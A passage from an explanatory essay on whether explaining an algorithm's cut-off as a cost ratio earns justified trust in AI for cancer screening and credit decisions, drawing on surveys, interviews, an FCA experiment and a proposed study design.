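| Thought they had enough information | 62% | 75% | 78% |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | 76% | 76% |

People who saw the exact rule felt better informed and more confident than those who saw only the data, but they did worse at the task, letting an average of 39% of the wrongful refusals stand, compared with 27% in the data-only group. Belton and colleagues suggest that seeing a stated rule encourages people to check whether the algorithm followed it rather than whether the rule is good.

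A cost ratio could have the same effect. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refuses anyone with a default risk of 14% or more, because a default costs 6 times as much as a wrongful refusal. She sees that her estimated risk is 17% and accepts the decision without asking whether the estimate is accurate or whether the ratio includes any of her own losses.

The experiment still differs from that case. It used a simplified algorithm, and a real lender might dispute two of the three errors, which were matters of judgement. Every participant also got some explanation, so the results show which kind worked best, but not whether explaining is better than saying nothing.

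### What the public thinks of the two uses

People start out with different attitudes to AI in cancer screening and in lending. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. It found that 86% thought AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan would be beneficial, while only 24% had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan.

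| | Cancer scans | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Most common benefit | Earlier detection (85%) | Faster and easier decisions (58%) |
| Worried about relying too much on technology | 64% | 57% |
| Worried about transparency | 41% | 54% |
| Another common worry | Who is accountable for mistakes (50%) | Ignoring individual differences (59%) |

On average, the perceived benefits outweighed the concerns for both cancer detection and credit scoring. The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* instead asked people to choose between pairs of AI uses, and found that they favoured AI that detects cancer but disliked AI that judges the risk of a borrower defaulting. The two findings are compatible, because people can think credit scoring does more good than harm and still prefer almost any other use of AI.

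In that survey, what the system was used for generally influenced people's choices more than the risks and benefits of that use. Belton and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment with a similar result, in which the type of decision an algorithm made affected people's sense of justice more than the way the decision was explained. If that holds generally, a lender that justifies its cost ratio very well might still earn less trust than a clinic that justifies its own poorly.

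Explanations are popular in principle. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 62% thought an explanation should always accompany an AI decision, and only 8% thought accuracy mattered more. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 61% chose information about how it reached decisions about them, but 65% chose a way to appeal and 72% chose laws and regulation. A lender that justified its cut-off but allowed no appeals would omit something slightly more people wanted.

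These answers show what people expect would reassure them. The FCA experiment is a reason for caution, because the explanations that satisfied people most also left them least able to spot an error.

### What Swedish women wanted to know

Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024) came closest to asking people about the cost ratio itself. For *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, they interviewed 16 women at a Stockholm hospital that was already testing AI on their mammograms. The interviewer explained that a more sensitive setting would cause more false alarms and a less sensitive one would miss more cancers.

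The women preferred the sensitive setting. They thought it was better for more people to face the anxiety of a false alarm than for the hospital to miss a cancer, and some saw the extra recalls as an act of solidarity with women who turned out to be ill. The interviewer's questions included no numbers, so we don't know whether the women would have accepted 20 false alarms for each extra cancer found, or 2,000.

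They also wanted the hospital to be open about the choice, with recall letters explaining that the AI's sensitivity might lead to more recalls. One woman suggested stating the percentage of recalled women who turn out to have cancer. Most patients would find that easier to understand than a cost ratio, but they couldn't work out the cut-off from it, because it is an average over everyone recalled, including many with obvious cancers, as in the Dutch programme.

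But the women's trust didn't depend on hearing a justification. They were confident that the health service would introduce AI only if it worked, and some felt no need for details if the professionals meant well. All accepted AI as long as a radiologist also took part. Of the 63 women invited, those who took part mostly had high trust in healthcare, so we can learn little from the interviews about how to win over someone who distrusts it.

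Viberg Johansson and colleagues also found that the women would forgive a radiologist for missing a cancer much more readily than they would an AI. The women felt that it is human to make mistakes, but that a machine in a hospital ought to work. Two of them gave the more practical reason that an AI might repeat the same mistake across many patients.

This creates a conflict between earning trust and minimising harm. A missed cancer does the patient the same harm whether a person or a machine missed it, so the cost ratio should be the same for both. A clinic that mainly wanted to protect its reputation would set the AI to recall more women than that ratio justifies.

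### What happens to trust after a mistake

A false alarm may discourage a woman from returning for screening. In *The WISDOM Study*, Esserman, Anton-Culver and colleagues (2017) cite research suggesting that one false positive can reduce later attendance by 37%. They present this as a possible effect, not an average for all programmes, and use it to argue for a new approach to screening that they were about to test.

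If false alarms keep women away from later screening, the cost ratio should include that harm. Suppose 80% of women normally return for their next mammogram. A 37% reduction would lower this to about 50%, so 30 of every 100 women with a false alarm would skip a screening they would otherwise have attended. If screening finds cancer in 4 women per 1,000, those absences would cause one missed cancer for about every 830 false alarms.

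| How long the women stay away | Increase in the harm of a false alarm | Cost ratio, if it was 32 before |
|---|---|---|
| One screening | 4% | 31 |
| Ten screenings | 38% | 23 |

Lost trust therefore affects the cost ratio only slightly if it leads women to miss a single appointment, but considerably if it leads them to give up screening altogether.

Honest information can also reduce attendance. According to Esserman and colleagues, women who learned about overdiagnosis viewed screening less positively and were less likely to plan to attend. Doctors who learned about the benefits and risks became far less willing to refer women in their forties. A programme that measured its success by attendance would have a reason not to mention overdiagnosis, but some of these women may have made a better decision because they knew about it.

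Concealing a missed case can damage trust even more. In 2018, the Irish public learned that CervicalCheck, the national cervical screening programme, had reviewed the earlier smear tests of women who later developed cervical cancer. The reviews found that some of the original results should have been different, but the programme had not told most of the women concerned. A published cost ratio could help the public understand why any screening programme misses some cases, but it would not excuse withholding a review's findings from the patient.

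Wrongful refusals of credit are much less likely to cause a scandal of this kind. A woman eventually learns of a screening error, either when she falls ill from a missed cancer or when she gets the all-clear after a false alarm. But when a lender refuses an applicant, usually neither of them finds out whether she would have repaid. A lender could therefore refuse thousands of creditworthy people without losing much trust, so public confidence is a particularly poor guide to whether the lender's cost ratio is right.

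### How to test the claim directly

An experiment to test the claim would have to compare a system that deserves trust with one that doesn't. Suppose researchers describe the first system to some people and the second to others, and vary the explanation. The invented figures below show the share of people who trust each system.

| Explanation | Sound system | Faulty system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
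| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Persuasive | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Informative | 65% | 30% | 47.5% |

If a study reported only average trust, the persuasive explanation would look better and the informative one would seem to have backfired, even though only the informative one helps people tell the two systems apart.

For lending, the researchers could tell every participant the default rate among applicants a lender only just approves, which would be 14% in one version and 5% in the other. Half the participants in each version would also read the lender's justification, which is that it refuses people at a 14% risk because a default costs 6 times as much as a wrongful refusal. The other half would read an equally long text on an irrelevant topic, such as how the lender stores its data.

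The justification is honest in the first version but false in the second, because a default rate of 5% at the cut-off implies a ratio of 19, not 6. If Wu, Blume and Yeung are right, the justification should raise trust in the honest lender. If it raises trust in the other lender just as much, people are responding to being given a reason, whether or not it is true. Another group could see the ratio of 6 without reasons, to separate the effect of justifying a number from the effect of disclosing it.

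Such an experiment would need about 3,000 people in each of the four main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that the justification changes trust by 5 percentage points more for one lender than for the other. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 750 people in each group.

A screening programme could randomly vary its invitation letters and count how many women return after a false alarm. Half the letters would state how many false alarms the programme accepts to find one more cancer, and why. If 4% of women have a false alarm, detecting a rise in the return rate among those women from 70% to 75% would take about 31,000 women in each half. The programme should also check how many women understood the letter, since a woman who knows the risks and decides not to return may still trust the programme.
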